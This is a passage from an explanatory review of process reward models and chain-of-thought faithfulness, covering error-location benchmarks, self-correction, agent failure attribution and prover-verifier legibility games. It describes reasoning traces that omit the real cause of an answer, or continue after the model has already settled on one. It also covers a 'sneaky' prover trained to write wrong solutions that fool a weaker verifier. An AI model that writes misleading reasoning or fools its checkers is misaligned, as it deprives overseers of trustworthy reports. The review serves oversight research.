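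This negative result deserves more weight than a single paper usually would, because researchers who propose a process reward usually publish the version that worked and rarely report how many others failed. But the result covers only two datasets and the scoring methods that one team tried, so it doesn't rule out process rewards for deduction in general. The examination questions in *GRACE* also require deduction, and adding the PRM raised scores on them by 2.5 points in the smallest model, 2.1 in the middle one and 0.4 in the largest.

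## Tests of whether step scores locate errors and help correct them

A process reward can improve a model even if many of its scores are wrong, because training averages over thousands of responses. Someone repairing a single trace can't rely on this averaging, so the scores must identify the faulty step in that trace, and knowing which step is faulty must help them correct it.

### Flagging a step and resuming before it

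People who call step-scored reasoning traceable have something like this procedure in mind. A PRM scores every step, and a program finds the first step that scores below a threshold. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the last step that passed.

Take a longer pen problem. A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens at 10 euros a box, gives away 6 pens and sells the rest for 2 euros each. Its profit is 60 euros. Here are two invented traces that get this wrong, and suppose that a PRM gives both the same scores:

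| Step | Score | Trace D | Trace E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | There are 12 boxes of 8 pens | There are 12 boxes of 8 pens |
| 2 | 0.95 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 96 − 6 = 90 | 96 − 6 = 80 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 90 × 2 = 160 | 80 × 2 = 160 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 160 − 120 = 40 | 160 − 120 = 40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags step 4 in both traces, which is the right place in trace D. There, the model resumes after step 3, works out that 90 × 2 = 180 and arrives at 60. It has to redo step 5, which was true and didn't depend on the mistake, but that adds little work here.

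The false step in trace E is step 3, which scored 0.93. The model resumes with 80 pens, multiplies by 2 and gets 160 again. Further attempts won't help unless the model contradicts a line it was told to keep. A person who checks the flagged step will find a correct multiplication and may dismiss the flag as a false alarm. Only a threshold between 0.93 and 0.95 would have singled out step 3, and nobody could have known that in advance.

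If the PRM rejects a correct step, the model repeats some work, but if it accepts an incorrect one, the repair builds on the error.

### How well checkers find the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, was an early large test of whether a checker can locate errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The checker has to name the earliest wrong step or declare that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled the first error in each solution, if there was one, with a reference solution to consult. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on the label, and discarded about 30%. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases in which the location of the error is open to dispute.

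The score, a version of F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the checker identifies the exact step that is wrong in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. A checker that accepts everything therefore scores 0. The PRM from *Math-Shepherd* averaged 31.5, while a PRM of the same size that the Qwen team trained on the human labels in PRM800K averaged 56.5. This fits the distinction between value labels and correctness labels, though the second PRM also started from a model specialised in mathematics. General-purpose models prompted to find the mistake often did better than either PRM. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9.

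ProcessBench also measures how often solutions with right answers contain at least one wrong step. The share was 3.5% for the primary-school problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the olympiad set where it was highest. Zheng and colleagues point out that this makes rollout labels less reliable on hard problems, because a continuation that reaches the right answer may also contain mistakes.

*PRMBench* (2025) tests PRMs on individual steps and groups its cases into simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model inserted the errors into correct solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that such errors may not resemble those that models make naturally. Its benchmark contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so knowing the final answer isn't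 enough to check them. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps.

Here are some scores for finding the first error, calculated in the same way on both benchmarks:

| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B (PRM) | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (general model) | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general model) | 58.0 | 2.5 |
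| GPT-5 (general model) | – | 69.7 |

The weak checkers failed because they approved nearly every step. Llama's published figures imply that it approved about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. In one benchmark case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single input. A mid-sized open model approved the step without mentioning the gap.

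Pandit and colleagues are too harsh in describing a score below 50 as worse than random guessing. That baseline suits a yes-or-no question, but these solutions have about nine steps each, so a random guess would seldom pick the right one. Even so, a PRM that looked reliable on the older benchmark lost more than half its score on harder problems with solutions from stronger models. These checkers all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

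A checker's score also depends on the method it uses. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked directly for the first error, and 75.7 when it graded every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. Several weaker models did worse with the second method. Longer reasoning also raised the step-grading score of the open model gpt-oss-120B, from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss model, a majority vote over many quick judgements was hardly better than a single one.

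*Hard2Verify* also reports that each model's grades for its own steps agreed with the human grades more often than its steps were correct, and concludes that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one. But a grader that approves every step agrees with the human grades as often as the steps are correct, so doing better than that shows only that the model flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

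Giving a checker a correct solution for comparison doesn't guarantee that it will find the mistake. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found this when testing models on students' wrong answers to word problems, where a tutor would need to locate the error.

*Hard2Verify* marks a step wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from an earlier mistake. In trace E, steps 3, 4 and 6 would be wrong and step 5 would be right. These labels help with repair because they show which steps are still usable after the mistake, whereas ProcessBench records only the first error.

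### Plausible wrong steps with high scores

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied the failure in trace E, where a plausible but wrong step gets a high score. On PRMBench, a seven-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team accepted 95.4% of the right steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 78.8% of the wrong steps. GenPRM-7B, by contrast, accepted only 26.1% of the wrong steps but rejected almost half of the right ones.

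The researchers blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although most of the complete solutions are wrong. A solution with nine correct steps and one wrong step counts as wrong but adds mostly correct steps to the data. Standard training treats each step as a separate choice between correct and wrong, so a PRM that can't tell which a step is does best by leaning towards correct.

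One of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the cause. They trained the Qwen PRM further on matched pairs of one right and one wrong step, so that the two were equally common. With the standard yes-or-no training, it still accepted 67.3% of the wrong steps. The original bias may be hard to undo, or the wrong steps may be hard to recognise.

Their remedy, called PRISM, trains the PRM to compare steps. Each pair has a right and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution, and training minimises this loss:

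loss = −log σ(score of the right step − score of the wrong step)

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the right step's score rises further above the wrong step's. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, this loss only widens the gap between them, whereas standard training pushes the wrong step's score hard towards 0, even though that step may share most of its content with the right one.

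PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. To get more without paying annotators, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and used them as wrong continuations. In the pen problem, "180 − 120 = 60" would be a wrong continuation of step 2, because the trace hasn't yet worked out either number. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs. They discarded pairs they considered too hard to learn from and trained the PRM on 132,000, in order from easy to hard. The method might help with miracle steps, since it penalises jumps to the result. But a low score can now mean that a step is true but premature, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell such a step from a false one.

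After this training, the PRM accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps instead of 69.3%. The share of right steps that it rejected rose from under 5% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade, but finding the first error requires the PRM to accept every step before it as well as reject the wrong one. If its mistakes on different steps were independent, the effect would be:

| Outcome | Original PRM | PRISM |
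|---|---|---|
| Finds an error at step 4 exactly | 27% | 35% |
| Finds an error at step 10 exactly | 20% | 16% |
| Clears a sound solution of ten steps | 62% | 26% |

By this estimate, PRISM helps with early errors and hurts with late ones. Its results on ProcessBench show a similar but milder pattern. On one set of olympiad problems, the share of first errors it found rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, while the share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. This reading assumes that the column labels in the paper's table are swapped, since switching them would make the table agree with the text. The F1 score improved slightly on primary-school problems and was flat or lower on the other three sets, so the abstract's claim of better F1 on both benchmarks doesn't hold for ProcessBench as a whole.

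The researchers' preference makes more sense for picking the best of many solutions. Suppose a share p of the solutions is right, and a scorer accepts all of those and a share α of the wrong ones. However many solutions the model writes, the chance of picking a right one levels off at:

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

If 30% of the solutions are right and the scorer accepts 20% of the wrong ones, at most 68% of the accepted solutions are right. Rejecting some right solutions, by contrast, only means that the model has to write more solutions. False alarms matter more to a person repairing a trace, who has to investigate each one.

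A small Qwen model trained with PRISM as the reward scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original PRM, but it did slightly worse on two of the other five benchmarks.

### Whether location leads to correction

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding a mistake separately from correcting it. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and following shuffled objects, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. The mistakes are easy to see. In one trace, the model is sorting four words and drops "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly located the mistake or recognised that there was none in only 52.9% of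 traces.

The researchers then gave models the true location of the mistake and let them continue from there. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little effect on answers that were already right. This is good evidence for the second half of the flag-and-resume procedure, since models could often correct a mistake once they knew where it was. But the locations came from reliable labels, and a PRM that accepts most wrong steps would often send the model back to the wrong place. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on other tasks, and it found mistakes better than a prompted large model, so locating errors better may not require bigger models.

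A more recent method trains one model to both find and correct errors. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains the model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. It then gives the model text that already contains a wrong step, and trains it to prefer a reply that points out the error and gives the corrected step over one that continues from the mistake. One version adds an explanation of the error, written by GPT-4o.

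Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the version with explanations raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on GSM8K. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also measured how many of its wrong steps the model flagged:

| Training | Right answers on MATH | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | – |
| First stage only | 51.8% | – |
| Both stages | 51.0% | 33.2% |
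| Both stages, with explanations | 51.7% | 35.9% |
| LEMMA, an earlier method | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| S²R, an earlier method | 48.7% | 54.6% |

The two earlier methods flagged more of the wrong steps, but their models answered fewer questions correctly than the untrained model. For this model on MATH, the correction training stage added nothing beyond the stage that taught better steps. The small gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model was finding and correcting its errors, and it still failed to flag about two-thirds of its wrong steps.

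The paper's explanation is that the earlier methods teach models to correct themselves too often. That is plausible, since a model can spoil a right step by "correcting" it, but the table doesn't show how often models try to correct right steps. The evidence is also confusing because the paper defines "self-correction rate" as how often corrected solutions end up right, but then discusses it as how often models correct themselves.

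One example from the paper shows that a model can correct an error after first locating it in the wrong place. A custodian needs 20 hours to clean a school and has five 8-hour days, so cleaning takes 50% of the time. The trained model divides 20 by 8 and gets 250%. Its output flags this as impossible and twice attributes the error to the multiplication by 100, then identifies the real mistake, which was to count one day instead of five. A reader would have to discard the wrong diagnosis before reaching the right one.

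### Failures in long tasks

Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run programs and pass results to one another. Their logs can be long, and an early mistake may only show at the end. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* For each failure, the task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

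This differs from finding the first wrong step in a proof, because an agent can make a harmless mistake, such as misspelling a search term but still reaching the right page. Like the advantage of a step, the definition depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but the annotators had to judge this from the logs.

Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The log often didn't contain enough information. For example, if an agent failed to find a fact on a website, the expert had to visit the site to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

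Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the failures of Magentic-One, a carefully hand-built system whose logs are especially long, the best accuracy for the step was below 9%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were not good enough for practical use either. All of these models are now old, so the figures are better evidence of how hard the task is, compared with the mathematics benchmarks, than of what current models can do.

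Knowing which agent made the error still helps a developer, who can rewrite that agent's instructions or replace it, but resuming the work requires knowing which step was wrong. Even then, resuming may be impossible if the agent has done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Written solutions never have this problem, because software can delete a false line of algebra.

### Whether anyone can check the checker

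When a PRM outputs only a score, such as 0.41, one can compare the score with a label but can't see the reason for it. Some newer reward models write out reasons before their verdict, so one can test the reasons too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* for models that choose the better of two responses.

"Rationale consistency" is the share of human experts' reasons for choosing a response that a model also gives. To measure it, the experts' explanations are split into separate points. The model chooses from the same responses and lists five reasons for its choice. Another language model then matches these reasons to the experts' points, with each reason allowed to match only one point.

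In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second response, mainly because the first left out the name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second response, but it praised the emojis and the heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, and made none of the experts' four points. The larger o3 made the same choice, but it checked the length and the name and made three of the four points.

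Across the whole test, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but the rationale consistency of o3-mini was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4. The researchers call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", though nothing in the test shows an intention to deceive. A model may also score low because it has a good reason that the experts didn't write down.

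As a remedy, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the product of two rewards, one for the right verdict and one for matching the reasons humans gave, so a right verdict with no matching reason received no reward. Rationale consistency reached 37%, compared with 25% for training on verdicts alone, and accuracy on two benchmarks rose by 3 and 7 points. DeepSeek's meta-verifier served a similar purpose by checking whether the flaws a verifier listed in a proof were real.

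Both methods use one language model to check another, which could require an endless series of checks. This is less of a problem if each check is easier than the last. Matching a reason to a list is much easier than judging a response, and two quite different models gave almost identical consistency scores when they did the matching. But people have to write the list, and long proofs or agent logs would require experts. Even then, a judge could learn to give the length and the missing name as its reasons while still choosing by the emojis.

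## Tests of whether the stated steps produce the answer

A model can write true steps and still reach its answer some other way, as in pen trace C. To test whether the steps produce the answer, researchers change the trace, rerun the model from partway through, or examine the network's internal activity. These methods measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same step.

### Cutting, editing and replacing the trace

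At Anthropic, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four changes on a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions:

- They cut the trace after a given sentence and made the model answer at once.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the trace and let the model continue.
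- They replaced the whole trace with dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's stated reasoning, the model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the edited sentence.

The trace mattered much more on some tasks than on others. On algebra word problems, removing the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Giving the model dots in place of a trace didn't raise accuracy, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit of a trace. Rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the choice of words.

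A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, answers depended less on the trace when the sums were easier or the model was larger. The likely explanation is that a model relies less on its trace when it can already answer the question, and this still applies even though the models tested are old.

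An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may have either not used the trace or corrected the inserted mistake. A changed answer shows that the model uses the text, but it may also rely on information that the text leaves out. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

The size of the edit matters too. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) repeated some of these tests in several languages. Replacing one word with its opposite changed 8% of answers, while paraphrases that should have kept the meaning changed 16%. The paraphrases altered far more of the text, so the difference doesn't show that wording matters more than truth.

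### Hints in the question

Another test changes the question rather than the trace by adding a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the suggested answer and its trace never mentions the hint, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. The test covers only the hint, so a trace that mentions it may still be misleading about other causes.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, gave a model a hint and also examined its steps more closely. They used 100 posts in which people had asked an online forum whether they had behaved badly, and most readers thought they had. The hint said that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters sided with the poster in 37 cases without the hint and 95 with it.

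The researchers also had the model continue 50 times from each step, to see whether any step changed the chance of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such a step appeared in 58% of responses without the hint and 15% with it. In one example, the model debates the case for several paragraphs and cites the expert just before it decides, but its final answer is almost certain from the first step. This trace would still pass a test that only checks whether the model mentions the hint.

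### Continuing from before and after a step

Making a model answer immediately after it states a plan can hide the plan's importance, because the model can't carry it out. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead let the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those from 100 that began just before it. From the second group, they used only continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They measured the difference between the two groups' answer probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

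One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's initial reasoning leads toward 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model starts to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The chance of a correct answer rises sharply at that sentence, but not if the model is forced to answer right after it, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

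Across 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier idea had the most influence. When the model was forced to answer partway through a trace, calculations appeared to matter most instead. Both results make sense, because a calculation changes what the model can answer at that point, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

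Step-level rewards based on correctness are hard to apply to decisions about what to do next. An annotator can easily judge whether 12 × 8 = 96 is true, but "let me convert this to decimal" is neither true nor false. A process reward model could score the calculations perfectly, but its scores would contain little information about the decision that led to them.

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. They used only ten problems, each of which the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and they excluded sentences after the point where the answer had become nearly certain. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that a model often brings back a removed idea later in the trace, so removing a sentence once can make it look less important than it is. For this reason, the paper also measures what happens when the idea is absent from the whole trace.

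### When the model has already settled on an answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They trained probes, small predictors that read the network's internal activations, to guess the final answer from part of a trace. They compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, a second language model that read the same partial trace and judged whether it had reached an answer. When a probe can predict the answer long before the monitor detects one, the text isn't revealing what the network already contains.

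The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from early in the trace, while the monitor's accuracy caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the two sets, the researchers calculated the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

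On an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

Signs of doubt, such as backtracking, may not reliably show when the model is really changing its mind. The paper's abstract says that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the paper's own figures show a weaker pattern, with 4.5 such signs per 100 steps in less confident responses and 2 in confident ones. The signs also did not consistently come just before or just after a shift.

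A probe can show that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but not that the model uses that information. The forced answers help because the model itself produces them. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often settle on an answer in a single step and then write further steps that leave its probability unchanged. If a PRM flags a false step after that point, resuming generation just before the false step will probably lead to the same answer. To change the answer, the person repairing the trace would have to go back further, and the false step doesn't show how far.

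### Whether the text shows which steps mattered

If some steps have much more influence than others, a reader needs to know which ones. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could identify these steps from the text. They collected responses to 180 mathematics problems from Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with extended "thinking mode" switched off, and a smaller set of responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with it on.

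They measured each step by its advantage, but instead of the chance of a right answer, they used the chance of the answer the response actually gave, right or wrong. A step counted as influential if it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fifty continuations are too few to detect such a change reliably at a single step, so the researchers looked for points where the chance shifted and stayed at its new level. When they repeated the analysis separately on each half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of the influential steps found in one half were also found in the other.

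Similar steps could have very different effects. In one geometry problem, a step about a possible error in the model's set-up of the problem changed nothing. After a later step about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, the chance that the model would reach its final answer, which was correct, rose from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test, only 1.8% of steps were influential. The researchers asked language models to rate each step's advantage, and also trained models, called critics, on the measured values. Both kinds of model were given the whole response and the correct answer.

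The main score is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A critic ranks all the steps by predicted influence. At each point down the list, precision is the share of the steps so far that are influential, and recall is the share of all influential steps found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. If two steps out of ten are influential and the critic ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first rank and 0.5 at the fourth, so the score is about 0.75. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of steps that are influential, which is close to 0.02 in this test.

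Even perfect predictions wouldn't score 1, because the measured influence is itself a noisy estimate. To find a realistic ceiling, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict the labels from the other half. The critics' results on held-out problems were:

| Measure | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling for PR-AUC | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
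| Influential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Ceiling for the top 0.5% | 61–62% | 72% |

Without the special training, the best judge scored only 0.065 across all responses. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

The text is therefore more useful for tracing what led a model to a wrong answer than for tracing what produced a right one. More than half of the critics' top 0.5% of steps in wrong responses were influential, but most of the steps they chose in right responses were not.

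Du and colleagues note that the influential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer. The good result for wrong answers may partly come from the critic learning to pick that line. Someone repairing the trace can already see the wrong answer, however, and wants to know what went wrong before it.

An analysis in the paper's appendix weakens the contrast further. When the researchers measured each step by its effect on the chance of a *correct* answer, which is closer to what someone repairing the reasoning needs, the critics' overall PR-AUC was only 0.028 to 0.092, against a ceiling of 0.60. Compared with chance, they did at least as well on right responses as on wrong ones. The text therefore helps to find the step that committed the model to its wrong answer, but there is little evidence that it helps as much to find the step that made a correct answer unlikely.

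The models were also small, and much larger ones may behave differently. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, as did those with thinking mode on, where influential steps were even rarer.

### Necessary steps with almost no advantage

The other 98% of steps may still be needed to reach the answer. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage. If a model reliably works out each part of a calculation, completing a part doesn't change its chance of success, even though it would fail without that part.

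They also prove how a step's advantage relates to a comparison with the alternatives:

advantage over other possible steps = advantage / (1 − probability of writing the step)

Suppose a model writes 12 × 8 = 96 in 95% of its attempts. It reaches the correct answer, 90, in 90% of the attempts that include this step and in 10% of those that write something else. The chance of success before the step is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so the step's advantage is 0.9 − 0.86 = 0.04. Dividing by the 0.05 chance of writing something else gives its advantage over the alternatives, 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. The influence test would miss this step, even though replacing 96 with 86 would probably make the answer wrong.

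With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues also conclude from this that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the chance of success at the first step depends on all the reasoning the model is about to write. A model that reliably carries out a long calculation would score high from the start even if it needed every line to reach the answer.

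### What training does to the link between steps and answers

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs meaningful steps. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the standard search algorithm A*, and a correct path. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. Because its rules are exact, a program can check every line of a trace.

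For other models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so that each one described a search through some unrelated maze. They then trained all the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. Each model in this table faced new mazes of the kind it had trained on:

| Mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths, before → after GRPO |
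|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The models trained on irrelevant traces found more correct paths than those trained on correct traces. A model trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes without loops, so writing a trace in a consistent format evidently helped, even when the trace described another maze. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from dots, but their model had never trained on them.

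In these mazes, correct traces made the models easier to check without making them more accurate. Before GRPO, a reader could verify nearly all of the first model's successful searches but none of the second's. However, the models learned the correct steps by imitation, so the experiment didn't test step-level rewards. It also measured whether the traces were valid but not whether the paths depended on them.

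The answer reward slightly improved the traces for mazes without loops but nearly halved the share of valid traces for mazes with loops. Accuracy could rise while the steps got worse, as with the pathology model that drifted.

Studies that use hints also show mixed results for outcome rewards. Boppana and colleagues cite work by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning made traces more faithful at first, but the improvement stopped before they were fully faithful. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained on outcomes mention hints more often than models trained with reward models that judge the reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that judging the reasoning makes it more faithful, but the survey compares different models, which differ in more than their reward.

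*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separately measures how much the model's answer changes as the researchers cut more of the trace and whether an outside checker can reach the same answer from the trace. Hint tests can mix up these two questions.

A limited search found no study that trained the same model with process rewards and with outcome rewards and compared the two on tests like these. The closest is the study of HERMES, the model that reads tumour images, but Duan and colleagues reported their edit test only for the version trained with both rewards. The search therefore found no direct evidence that step-level rewards make answers depend more or less on the written steps.

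Some researchers reward models for answers that depend on their stated reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains models to decide whether to intervene. It gives a correct decision a reward of 1, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision, and gives a wrong decision nothing. *CRoS* (2026) gives right answers a bonus based on how strongly they depend on the whole trace. Both rewards address causal faithfulness more directly than a score for correct steps does, but neither bonus requires the steps to be true. With the *Why2Speak* reward, a model could in principle get the bonus by arguing for the wrong decision first and switching to the right one at the end.

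## Studies of people checking model reasoning

Even if every step of a trace is correct and the answer depends on the steps, a reader may not be able to check them in the time available. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, annotated 13 traces totaling 2,030 sentences, about 156 each. At five seconds per sentence, an average trace would take 13 minutes to read, without looking anything up. A short trace can be just as hard to check if a correct step skips a long calculation or relies on a theorem the reader doesn't know. Model judges have different limits, so only tests with people can show how legible a trace is to people.

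### A strong prover and a weak verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment, which was run at OpenAI. A strong model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, wrote solutions to primary-school word problems. A much weaker model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution's final answer matched the answer key. In the main run, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation.

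The prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier when it plays the helpful role, and incorrect solutions that convince the verifier when it plays the sneaky role. Each round starts with a verifier newly trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so tricks that fooled the previous verifier tend to stop working.

For each problem and role, the algorithm subtracts the average verifier score from the score of each solution. A solution with a below-average score gets −1. Any other solution gets its adjusted score, with a minus sign if its answer doesn't suit the role. With invented scores for four solutions, the rewards would be:

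| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution earns less reward than an incorrect but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this design because training worked less well with a reward that ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. This choice may also help explain why the game reduces accuracy.

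### What people could check in 45 seconds

The researchers gave 75 contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, along with any problem whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

The researchers also trained a prover only to get right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The contractors took longer to judge these solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Legibility fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to check the solution.

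In the game, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over successive rounds until it matched their accuracy on the starting model's solutions. The final solutions were therefore no more legible than those the model wrote before the training, but the model was much more accurate. Training with the game produced about half the accuracy gain of training on answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the original result as about 60% accuracy with the game and 80% without it. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax, though they acknowledge that they could have stopped the answer-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible.

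The contractors judged whether a solution was correct, but the paper defines correctness by the final answer. By that definition, a contractor who rejected pen trace A because both of its lines are false would have been mistaken. The contractors also didn't have to say which step was wrong, so the experiment measured whether people can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, not whether they can locate an error.

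### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose partly because their design used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another turn the result into a legible solution.

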